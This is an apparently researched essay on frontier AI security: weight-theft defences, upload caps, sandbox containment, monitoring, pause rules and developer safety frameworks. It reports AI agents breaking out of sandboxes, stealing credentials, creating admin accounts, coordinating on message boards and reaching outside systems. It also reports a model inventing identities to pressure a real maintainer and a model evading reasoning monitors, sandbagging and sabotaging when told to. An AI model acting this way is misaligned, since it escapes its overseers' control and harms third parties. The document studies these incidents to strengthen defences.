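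AI helps most with the hacking categories on RAND's list and much less with bribery or breaking into a building. Astra was hardly better than its predecessor at avoiding detection in Irregular's tests, and a large AI company has a security team watching its network. The developer also has its newest model before anyone else and can use it to look for flaws in its own systems.

Still, these advantages may not be enough. International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) reported that in July, OpenAI's agents reached hundreds of the company's stored secrets. The agents started inside OpenAI's network. Most thieves would not, but one who gained a foothold there would be in a similar position.

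I think the argument holds for models that can carry out whole intrusions and supports aiming for SL4. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reaches a similar conclusion and recommends starting with the models that companies use only internally, which are often the most capable and sometimes have no safeguards. Developers should also test their defences against each new model, because reaching a security level last year is little evidence that those defences would stop an attacker using this year's agents.

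### Slowing a theft down

The large size of model weights gives defenders an advantage they don't have with emails or source code. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* proposed capping the total data that can leave the servers running a model. Even an attacker with complete control of those servers could then steal the weights only slowly.

Suppose the weights take up one terabyte, or a million megabytes, and a device on the only outgoing link allows one megabyte per second:

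time = size ÷ speed = 1,000,000 MB ÷ 1 MB per second = 1,000,000 seconds ≈ 11.6 days

An uncapped link a thousand times faster would carry the same file in under 17 minutes. The cap gives staff more than a week to notice that something is wrong and disconnect the link.

They do have to notice in time. The three days AISI needed in July would have been soon enough, but the seven months Anthropic took to find its January break-in would not.

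The cap also has to be high enough to serve customers. One megabyte per second is 86 gigabytes a day, but *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* estimates that OpenAI sends out about a terabyte of text daily. A cap high enough for all that text would let a thief copy out a one-terabyte model in roughly a day. The post's discussion suggests that theft may be harder than this, since weights may be as large as 10 terabytes and a thief who used the whole link would cut off every customer, which someone would surely notice. Compressing the customers' text would also help, because the developer could then set a lower cap.

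An estimate of the delay based on file size alone may be too long, because Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found that an attacker could make the weights considerably smaller before sending them. A developer should therefore set the cap with a wide margin and use it alongside other protections.

### Where developers stand today

No leading developer publishes enough for outsiders to work out its security level. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, estimated that most leading laboratories were just finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and others well behind, but said this was "not publicly stated anywhere". A year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the leading companies broadly at SL3.

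Estimates for individual companies are even less certain. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* guesses that OpenAI is slightly above SL2, accepts Google DeepMind's claim to have reached SL2, and calls xAI's claim of security against non-state thieves very implausible. The post also notes that Anthropic narrowed its security standard shortly before having to meet it.

These estimates agree fairly well, but that is weak evidence that they are right. The people making them know one another's work, nobody has published an outside audit against RAND's lists, and companies have good reasons not to describe their defences in detail. A single security level for a whole company can also mislead. Anthropic, for example, allows only approved programs to run on some systems, which is an SL4 measure. It also limits outgoing data, a control that MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect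 Limits for AI Verification* traces to the company's 2025 security rules. But it enforces this limit through the network, while SL4 specifies hardware.

Most of the known lapses are simple. In April 2026, an unauthorised group reportedly used Mythos Preview through access that Anthropic had given to a contractor, on the day the company launched Project Glasswing. There are no reports that the group copied the model. The month before, a configuration mistake had revealed Mythos Preview's existence early, and Anthropic had accidentally published the source code of Claude Code. In earlier cases, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023, and a Google engineer took more than 500 documents about chip designs.

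RAND counts one clear case of leaked weights, involving a Meta model in 2023, and one arguable case, involving a Mistral model in early 2024. In both, someone outside the company who had legitimate access seems to have leaked the weights, so stronger defences against hackers would not have helped.

The lack of any confirmed theft since then is only mildly reassuring, because a spy service that had copied a model would have no reason to announce it. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and such intruders often stay hidden for years.

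### Can any protection stop a state?

Some RAND experts doubted that a developer could protect its model weights from a leading state, and they had good examples. Hackers and insiders have taken secrets from American intelligence agencies, which have far larger security budgets and stronger legal powers than an AI company. If a leading state can always get in, a developer has little reason to spend money trying to keep it out.

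This would be a good objection if every attack were a top-priority operation by a leading state. But RAND expects only a handful of those, while leading states can each run more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 is meant to stop. Better protection also helps by making each attack less likely to succeed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer faces ten serious attempts in a year and each has a 20% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 89%. If better security cuts the chance per attempt to 2%, the yearly risk falls to about 18%, which is a large improvement even though the developer still isn't safe from everyone.

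Time matters as well. An operation that takes a state two years may deliver a model that is no longer worth stealing.

### The cost to research

Strict security would make AI research slower and less pleasant. RAND's experts disagreed over whether to cut the number of people with access to the weights to a few dozen or fewer. Thiergart, who wants SL5, said in the 2025 talk that government clearances take too long for the industry, that the strictest kinds of compartmentalisation would reduce productivity too much, and that few engineers would agree to move to a data centre in the desert. Government-style vetting is also harder because many of the industry's best researchers in the United States are foreign citizens.

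Competition makes this worse, because a company that slows down to improve security may fall behind one that doesn't. Nevo notes that the company would bear only part of the harm if its weights were stolen. Hospitals and surveying firms would bear much of the rest.

Nevo responds by proposing to build the facilities, chips and tools now and switch them on only if they are needed, so that having the option doesn't slow research. But Nevo expects highly secure data centres to need tens of billions of dollars and government support. Switching them on could also take too long. The Task Force hopes to activate SL5 within six months, but Mythos Preview arrived two months after Opus 4.6 and was far better at writing exploits. A developer that waited for test results before switching on the stricter rules could have a dangerous model on less secure machines for months.

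Better tools can reduce some of the conflict between security and research. Most researchers need to use a model or measure its behaviour, and few need to copy it, so a well-designed interface can let them work without direct access to the weights. Developers could also try security rules on a few internal models first to find out which rules slow people down.

### Open-weight models a few months behind

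Another objection is that keeping weights secret achieves very little if anyone can soon download a model that hacks equally well, because a thief could wait for that model instead of stealing one.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models lagged four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. It compared each open-weight model with the earlier closed model that performed about as well on 70 short hacking tasks and on AISI's simulated networks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry, found a similar lag using a separate index.

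| Open-weight model | Test | Matching closed model | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI's short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI's simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI's short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's index | The best closed models of the time | 6–7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | AISI's newer simulated networks | Claude Mythos 5 | About 4–5 months |

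The lag was not always obvious from one model to the next. On July 23, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported a joint British and American test of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Moonshot released the successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October and its weights in November, and AISI found that it had caught up with Anthropic's June model. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reported that K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks and that each successful attack cost about $42.

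These measurements weaken the case for guarding old models. Once an equally capable model is free to download, a hacker gains almost nothing by stealing the closed one, and a developer could reasonably move its strictest protection to a newer model.

A lead of a few months is still valuable for the newest models. AISI treats the lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers have anything similar. A theft on release day would eliminate that time. The real lead is also longer than the table shows, because AISI counts from a model's release and developers have their models in-house before then. Part of the lead depends on security, since a rival that stole weights or insights would catch up sooner.

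Thiergart gives another reason to protect models even if Chinese developers catch up. Someone who can access the weights may be able to alter them as well as copy them, and companies in a close race have more reason to fear sabotage.

The lag also gives a rough idea of how long protection has to last. If open-weight models catch up within seven months, a cap on outbound data that made stealing a one-terabyte model take seven months would leave a thief with little reason to try. That cap would be about 54 kilobytes per second, or lower if the thief could shrink the weights. No popular chatbot could operate under it, but an unreleased model that does most of its work inside an enclave might.

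## How can developers contain their own models?

Most computer security tries to keep strangers out. A surveying firm, for example, installs security updates and requires two-factor authentication to stop attackers from running commands on its web server. A developer testing an agent can't rely on this approach, because the agent has to run commands to do its work. It starts with access that an outside attacker would have to gain, and it usually has a login, tools and plenty of compute as well.

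In that respect an agent is more like a dishonest employee than a burglar, and companies have long had ways of limiting what employees can do. But some of these, such as background checks and the threat of prosecution, have no effect on a model. Hacking tests add another difficulty, because attacking systems is the agent's job. Staff who see an attack in progress have to work out whether the target is the machine they assigned to the agent or somebody else's.

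The chance of an escape also grows with the number of test runs. Anthropic's search in July covered 141,006 runs. If a sandbox failed in only one run in 100,000, a testing programme of that size would still have about a 76% chance of at least one escape. Agents can also share what they find, as OpenAI's did, so one escape may lead to many more.

### Several barriers instead of one

OpenAI says its old test setup balanced security against usefulness. It blocked direct internet access but left an indirect route through shared services such as the package server.

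OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set out the company's new approach on August 18, and its technical report added detail eight days later. Under the new design, OpenAI assumes that an agent may already control any single job, service or machine, and tries to limit what the agent could do from there.

The innermost barrier separates the agent's code from the computer that runs it. OpenAI now requires high-risk or untrusted code written by a model to run inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with restricted access to the real one. The company also requires stronger isolation for software that only reads a model's output, because a malicious output might take over that software.

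This barrier will sometimes fail, as it did in July when two agents took control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes. The next barrier is the network, where OpenAI uses two separate sets of controls, one at the sandbox and one in the larger cluster of machines around it. Traffic may go only to approved destinations, and a job can't change its own limits. The last rule addresses a problem from July 19, when agents with stolen credentials created new network connections that could have exposed part of OpenAI's internal systems to the internet.

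Shared services need the same treatment, because an agent that takes one over may reach everything connected to it. OpenAI removed the package server from this research environment and is isolating, restricting or replacing the other services that high-risk jobs can still reach.

Least privilege means giving each account only the access its work requires. Many of OpenAI's agents had used one shared login for the package server, which helped them find one another's messages and gave them a starting point for taking over the server. On July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. OpenAI is also cutting back "standing" privileges, which are access rights that an account holds even when no one is using them. Anthropic has reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to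 systems that hold model weights or customer data.

Using several barriers helps only if one failure doesn't open them all. In OpenAI's tests on software like that in its own sandboxes, Astra broke four of five runtimes and one of three proxies. If an agent had to break both a runtime and a proxy, and their failures were independent, it would succeed about 27% of the time, compared with 80% for a runtime alone. These samples are tiny, but 27% would be far too high for a test that runs thousands of times. OpenAI also warns that models may attack the security controls themselves, so those need their own protection.

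### Locking up the weights and testing the locks

Encryption protects a model's weights if an agent or a thief reaches where they are stored. A research company keeps many checkpoints of its models, and each needs encryption.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had to find and lock away every checkpoint of the research model mainly responsible. By July 23, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving that family of models and locked down the weights. Two days later the company stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. On July 29 it shut down one more checkpoint from the same family, a little-used one that the first search had missed. OpenAI then moved the checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. A developer can do this quickly only if it already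 has a reliable record of where its models are.

Even a well-built environment gets weaker as people change it. Two teams may each make a change that is harmless on its own, but together the changes may open a path that neither intended. OpenAI is therefore building tools that use its own models to attack its research environment regularly. Anthropic has used its models to look for weaknesses in its sandboxes since it began developing Mythos Preview.

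Anthropic also searched the records of its recent internal tests after July. It found no case of a model breaking out of Anthropic's own sandbox software to reach outside resources. Models had exploited various configuration mistakes, but none of these led to the compromise of an outside system. At Anthropic, configuration mistakes have so far been a bigger problem than weak sandbox software, and they are also easier to find by regular testing.

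OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. People can't check thousands of settings every day, so models will have to do some of this work. But containment then depends partly on whether the models doing the checking behave well, so a developer would be wise to have people repeat a sample of the checks.

### Who can stop a run

On June 27, OpenAI's staff investigated an alert and let the hacking test continue. Under the new procedure in its August plan, the company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting something worrying. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

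Staff now need a reason to let a test continue, whereas in June they needed a reason to stop it. If the new rule had applied to the June alert, they would have had to pause the test, because their own investigation had confirmed that the activity was real.

Staff could take up to the allowed hour to pause the activity after the system detected it. That would have been fast enough to stop most of the attack on Hugging Face, where agents took nearly 13 hours to spread from one server to several clusters. But some of the damage happened faster. According to the timeline in OpenAI's technical report, agents posted Hugging Face's credentials on their message board 26 minutes after they first obtained secrets from a server.

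Under OpenAI's rule, staff decide whether to pause, according to the company's own account, although *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) described the pause as automatic. In late August, OpenAI was still working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers a page, and it says it eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems. Anthropic's system for its internal hacking tests already blocks suspicious actions before they run, without waiting for a person.

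Acting quickly means stopping some harmless work. If a monitor wrongly flagged one run in 1,000, it would have raised about 141 false alarms across Anthropic's 141,006 test runs. The July search found real intrusions in six of those runs. People who see that many false alarms may start to assume that the next one is false too. Reviewers at Anthropic have made a similar mistake, sometimes dismissing correct warnings about flawed training exercises, which then stayed in use longer than they should have. Requiring conclusive evidence before anyone dismisses a warning makes this mistake less likely but causes more interruptions.

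Staff also need the means to stop a run and clear authority to do it. In July, OpenAI took about five and a half hours after the alert to begin stopping the tests. It is now developing a tool that can halt tests across the company by type of agent, job or task. Its revised response plan is meant to settle in advance who may pause an activity, isolate a system, tell the people affected and approve a restart.

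OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of everything Astra does with tools, and of all reinforcement learning and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored activity. OpenAI acknowledges that monitoring has limits, which is one reason to keep the other barriers.

### Astra inside OpenAI

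A developer's own staff are usually the first to use a new model for real work. They may connect it to the company's code and internal systems, which can give it more valuable access than a test agent has. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, treats internal use as a separate stage between research and public release, with alignment tests and close monitoring as the main protections.

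OpenAI's safety policy requires safeguards for a Critical model like Astra even inside the company. According to OpenAI, staff could not use Astra as a coding agent until it had passed a set of alignment tests. OpenAI then restricted access for an initial period before extending it to more employees. It also encrypted the checkpoints, tightened their access controls, and paused any job that didn't yet meet the rules.

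The restricted period gives staff a chance to find problems that the tests missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes an earlier case in which the company paused limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks after seeing failures that its existing tests had not covered. OpenAI built new tests from those failures, began monitoring whole sequences of actions, and gave users more control before restoring limited access.

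A model's willingness to break out matters as much as its ability. The chance of an escape in any one run is:

chance of escape = chance that the agent tries × chance that an attempt succeeds

In one test, OpenAI gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and left tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, pursued those targets in 56% of runs. Astra never did. Reducing attempts from 56% of runs to 1% would reduce escapes from the same sandbox by a factor of 56, if each attempt were as likely to succeed as before. Astra's attempts would probably succeed more often than Sol's, however, because Astra is better at hacking.

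OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. This improvement is much smaller than the fall from 56% to zero. A week after publishing the Astra system card, OpenAI added a warning that finding no failures in its tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable elsewhere, partly because a model may recognise that it is being tested. The barriers therefore have to be strong enough to contain a model that behaves worse outside the tests than in them.

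### What the pauses cost

| Organisation | What it stopped | For how long |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Advanced models in its research clusters running code or using tools that could reach the internet | Restored job by job; many Astra jobs were still paused on August 18 |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until August 28 |
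| Anthropic | Hacking tests of unreleased models | Briefly for internal tests; outside tests had also resumed by August 31 |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning exercises | Several weeks; some were still paused on August 31 |
| AISI | Its highest-risk hacking tests | About two months |

OpenAI reassigned staff to security, safety and alignment work, and says the changes brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It moved safety and alignment research to the new environments first, so that the pause would delay that work less than other research. Some smaller experimental training runs were still on hold at the start of September.

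Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the Astra delay might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability. However, OpenAI released Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after deciding on August 7 that it might be at the Critical level.

Anthropic made its largest sacrifice in April, before the summer's incidents, when it reassigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Mythos Preview had made the company a more attractive target. Product teams stopped developing most new features, and some researchers moved from training to safeguards and security. Each team had to meet strict conditions before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. Among other changes, the company set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic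 by default and made internal services verify one another's identity before communicating.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that "serious preventative controls" still seemed to be missing. This criticism is partly fair, because when OpenAI published its technical report in late August, it was still developing the company-wide stop tool, the automatic shutdown and the rules for grading alerts by severity. But it had already removed the package server and required stronger isolation, which are both preventative controls.

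### Outside testers

Anthropic's work in April did little to secure its test environments, especially those run by other organisations. All four incidents it later found happened in exercises built by Irregular. An outside tester may receive an unreleased model with its hacking safeguards reduced, which is about the riskiest form in which a model leaves a developer's direct control. The developer's own security is of little help if the tester's sandbox is badly configured.

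Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models in this condition to commit to a set of practices that Anthropic also follows. By default, the test runs in a sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model, through Anthropic's interface. The keys to that interface stay outside the sandbox. Testers should check this setup before every evaluation.

Developers should also have the model try to break out of its sandbox before the real test begins. The model first examines the configuration for weaknesses and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise closely, the internet stays disconnected, and ideally the exercise runs inside a second sandbox. Anthropic recommends doing this at length, since the real test may run thousands of times.

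Testers should then confirm that the task has a solution and tell the model which targets and actions are allowed. Anthropic advises them to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The second sentence may be false, as it was in the incidents Anthropic reported in July. During the test, a monitor should check the model's actions against the permitted scope, and alert a person and end the run if the model goes beyond it.

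In Anthropic's four incidents, checking the internet connection would have helped more than confirming beforehand that the task was solvable, because in two of them the target went offline partway through the run. Testers therefore also need to monitor the target during the run and give the agent a working way to quit.

These practices rely mostly on testers checking their own work. Developers could also inspect the sandbox themselves before handing over access, though an outside tester might reasonably worry about losing some independence.

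### Realistic tests and safe ones

AISI had judged the risk of giving agents internet access acceptable for earlier models, and admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. It now requires testers to justify internet access each time, and is building finer controls into its cyber ranges. It is also adding checks that the agent can solve each task in the intended way. As a general rule, AISI says good containment shouldn't depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries.

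Closing the internet connection during a test makes the results less informative. An agent that can't look up a newly published flaw or download a tool may fail at an attack that a criminal's agent would complete. The developer would then underestimate what the model can do and might release it with safeguards that are too weak.

Testers can recover some of the lost realism by copying useful tools and documents into the sandbox beforehand. OpenAI blocks its high-risk jobs from direct or indirect internet access, except through a service that supplies stored copies of web content to work that needs them. Other research jobs can fetch live pages with case-by-case approval. Any such service has to be well protected, because the package server was also an intermediary meant to give agents only what they needed.

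Live systems and real people are hard to reproduce in a sealed test. Because the agent could contact a real software maintainer, AISI learned that Mythos 5 would invent identities and pressure that person. AISI said this was the first time it had seen risks from autonomy and deception so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. A sealed test with simulated people might have produced the same behaviour, but the model might also have recognised more easily that it was being tested. Still, the maintainer had never agreed to take part, and AISI could have looked for the behaviour with volunteers first.

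Stopping the tests altogether is costly too. Both Astra and Mythos 5.1 came out while AISI's highest-risk hacking tests were on hold.

Anthropic now allows internet access in outside tests of unreleased models only after working with the tester to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its permitted scope. This condition seems right, and it could support a compromise in which testers run most attempts in a sealed environment and a few with tightly limited access under live supervision. They could then use the difference in results to estimate how much the sealed tests understate the model's ability. The supervised runs would be slow, since watching twelve attempts, each as long as the quickest one through Zero Energy, would take about 64 hours.

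## What have developers committed themselves to?

After the July break-ins, OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves which work to pause and for how long. The delay to GPT-6 Astra, however, partly followed a promise OpenAI had published more than a year earlier, setting out what it would do if a model became that good at hacking. Most leading developers have published similar promises, usually called frontier safety frameworks. These are voluntary, although lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since drawn on them, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI.

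### How a safety framework works

A developer sets a capability threshold, which describes an ability that would be dangerous, and tests each new model for that ability. If a model has it, the developer promises to put certain safeguards in place before releasing the model or, in some cases, before developing it further.

OpenAI staff first run automated tests, having decided beforehand which scores would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. A group of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results and can ask experts to test further. If the group decides that the model has crossed a threshold, a separate report must list the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, and the evidence that those safeguards work. The group then recommends whether to go ahead.

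OpenAI sets two thresholds for models' hacking ability. A model at the High level can automate either whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. OpenAI promises safeguards before it releases such a model. At the Critical level, which Astra reached, OpenAI also promises safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

These promises cover only severe harm, which for OpenAI means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document written to meet legal requirements, sets a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. Nobody has reported losses near either threshold from the 2026 break-ins. A company's models could therefore break into someone else's database without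 causing any harm that its framework covers.

The Frontier Model Forum found in February 2026 that most of its members' cyber thresholds were variations on two scenarios, in which a model either lets people with little hacking experience carry out sophisticated attacks or carries out an entire attack alone. The Forum advises developers to start from the worst plausible outcomes, such as an attack on critical infrastructure, and identify which steps attackers now find hardest. Developers can then test their models on those steps and concentrate their safeguards there.

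The Forum admits that many thresholds depend on a model giving "significant" or "meaningful" help, and that its members haven't agreed how much help that is. It also says members wrote their thresholds mostly with novices in mind and said little about skilled, well-funded attackers. That focus on novices looks like a mistake after Anthropic reported in September that Russian-speaking spies had used its models.

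### The companies compared

| Company | Version | Cyber threshold | If the safeguards aren't ready |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | High and Critical, as above | High: no release. Critical: development halts until OpenAI has specified safeguards for that level |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | Until February 2026: a model that greatly enhances or automates sophisticated, destructive attacks | No promise to pause |
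| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | No general release |
| Meta | February 2025 | Automated takeover of a well-protected company network; automated exploitation of critical zero-days | High risk: no release. Critical risk: development stops |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Four levels, from low to critical | Development and release pause |
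| xAI | August 2025 | A limit on how often the model answers restricted requests | No release above the limit |

Meta's thresholds are the most concrete. One covers a model that finds and exploits flaws in popular, well-secured software before defenders can fix them, and Astra's attack on a stable browser release looks like an example. Google DeepMind's threshold is harder to apply, because someone has to estimate how much real-world harm a model would add. xAI's August 2025 framework set a limit of one answer in 20 restricted requests. That limit measures how well the safeguards work, not how well the model can hack.

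The promises about protecting model weights also differ. OpenAI lists measures such as encryption, detailed logs, multi-factor login and approval by more than one person. Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale and recommends roughly SL2 for a model at its cyber threshold. SL2 should stop one skilled professional but not a criminal syndicate, which is weak protection for a model that can write zero-day exploits. Still, readers can tell from Google's recommendation, but not from OpenAI's list, which attackers the protections are meant to stop.

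Anthropic's log of changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2026) includes detailed security plans from October 2024, which the company called non-binding. Staff would get only temporary access to model weights, after giving a reason and getting a colleague's approval, and fake weights would help expose intruders. The security standard Anthropic later applied had originally excluded only highly sophisticated insiders under a state's control from the threats it covered. In May 2025, the company widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and any insider compromised by a state. Anthropic called the change minor, but it was a real reduction in the standard's scope, because RAND lists bribing or coercing employees among the main ways to steal weights.

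OpenAI has also reserved the right to lower its requirements if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, it would have to rigorously confirm that this had happened, announce the change, judge that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer. The last condition means little if the other model is open-weight, because anyone can run such a model with no safeguards.

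### Astra, from warning to release

On the night of August 6, after only a few days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI treats a threshold as crossed when it cannot rule that out, which is sensible, since a definite finding took until September 1.

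In April 2025, OpenAI promised to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards and security controls. It later paused only the work on Astra that fell short of stricter new security rules and let the rest continue. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, as its framework required. Slowing development is a weaker step than the halt OpenAI had promised.

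OpenAI could reply that its stricter rules specified a Critical standard, so the reason to halt no longer applied. This is a fair reading of the words, but OpenAI wrote the rules just as it came to need them, and outsiders had no earlier standard to compare them with. The detailed examples in its framework are for High models. In 2025, OpenAI had said that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. On August 18, it was still describing that update as future work, and it released Astra about two weeks later.

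So OpenAI followed the purpose of its rule more closely than its wording. It added protections and accepted delays, which a company that ignored its framework would not have done.

When OpenAI planned the safeguards for Astra's release, it considered three catastrophes in particular: an exploit that spreads by itself through widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure such as industrial control systems, and a break-in to the international financial system that costs billions of dollars. It also considered users who split an attack into harmless-looking requests across several accounts, as the GTG-1002 hackers split theirs across many copies of Claude.

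Astra resists manipulation better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI tested both models with prompts designed to trick them into giving forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of the time and Sol 59%. If each prompt had the same independent chance of working, an attacker who tried five would succeed at least once about 36% of the time against Astra and 93% against Sol. The attacker would still have to get past the classifiers and account monitoring. The comparison probably overstates Astra's advantage, because OpenAI built the prompts to beat earlier models.

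Another safeguard, OpenAI's monitoring of the reasoning a model writes before it acts, has become weaker. OpenAI found that Astra controls what it writes there better than Sol did and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. Without such instructions, Astra was less likely than Sol to break security rules. But OpenAI was relying on the monitors as a backup in case the model's training failed, and a model whose training had failed might well try to evade them.

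In late September, CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that OpenAI would not release a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar". Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was available by December.

### Vetted access

OpenAI first released Astra on September 3 to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak Access programme, and paying ChatGPT customers and software developers were due to get it within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

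Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* reports that the widely released version can review code for flaws and fix them but refuses to write even a demonstration exploit. OpenAI gave the stronger hacking abilities to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to approved defenders through Daybreak Blue. It warned that the safeguards would at first interrupt some legitimate work, including defensive work and long tasks unrelated to security. On November 5, it announced GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised product for security work, according to OpenAI's *Safety* news page.

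Anthropic had started restricting access five months earlier, when it offered Mythos Preview only to selected organisations through Project Glasswing. It still limits its Mythos models to approved customers. *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), a blog post, complained that every lab now has a model the blog's readers can't use. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) also likened OpenAI's approach to Anthropic's, and noted that the Pentagon had reaffirmed its ban on Mythos the same day.

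OpenAI's restrictions followed from a threshold it had published in advance. Anthropic also restricted Mythos Preview, which it launched between February and May 2026, but none of the policy changes it recorded in those months mentions hacking. It is therefore hard to predict which test result would lead Anthropic to restrict its next model or open Mythos to everyone.

Vetted access gives defenders time to fix flaws before attackers have an equally capable model. The surveying firm would probably never apply for it, but would benefit if the makers of its web software did. The weak point is the approved customers' own security. An unauthorised group reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview through a contractor on the day Glasswing launched, and criminals have used stolen AI keys to run attacks for weeks. OpenAI counts hijacked accounts and use outside the approved purpose among the risks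 it has to cover, so vetting customers once isn't enough.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in September 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. It dropped this commitment in version 3.0 (2026), which took effect on February 24, 2026.

Anthropic mainly argued that pausing unilaterally could make the world less safe. If careful companies stopped while others continued, it wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Firstpost, an Indian news site, reported that the company also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive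 as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

In place of the promise, Anthropic now publishes safety goals in a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" and estimates of the danger from its models in "Risk Reports". In April it added a sentence confirming that it could still pause whenever it thought it appropriate. Later that month it allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that chooses some of its directors, to request outside reviews of the Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers.

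Anthropic moved about 150 engineers to security and related work in April and stopped some training for several weeks in the summer, though no rule required it to do either. But a binding promise matters most when a company doesn't want to keep it, such as when a rival is about to release something better, and Anthropic now promises least in that situation.

Anthropic argues that a pause would hand the lead to less careful rivals. Over the summer, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, delayed Astra, and still released what it called the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed. This is some evidence that a developer can pause briefly without falling behind. Anthropic's argument is stronger for a pause of a year or more, which neither company has tried. Open-weight models are four to seven months behind, so a year would be long enough for them to catch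 up.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi says that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some concluded no laboratory's safety promises are worth anything. That last conclusion goes too far, since OpenAI's framework did delay Astra. Whether Anthropic broke its commitments depends on what readers took the original policy to be. Anthropic had always said it would revise the document, but anyone who relied on the pause commitment as a lasting limit found that the company could remove it with a new version.

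The dispute resumed in November, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web (November 2026) reported that the signers accuse the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and that the organisers also cited the February decision. Signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. By November 24, the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

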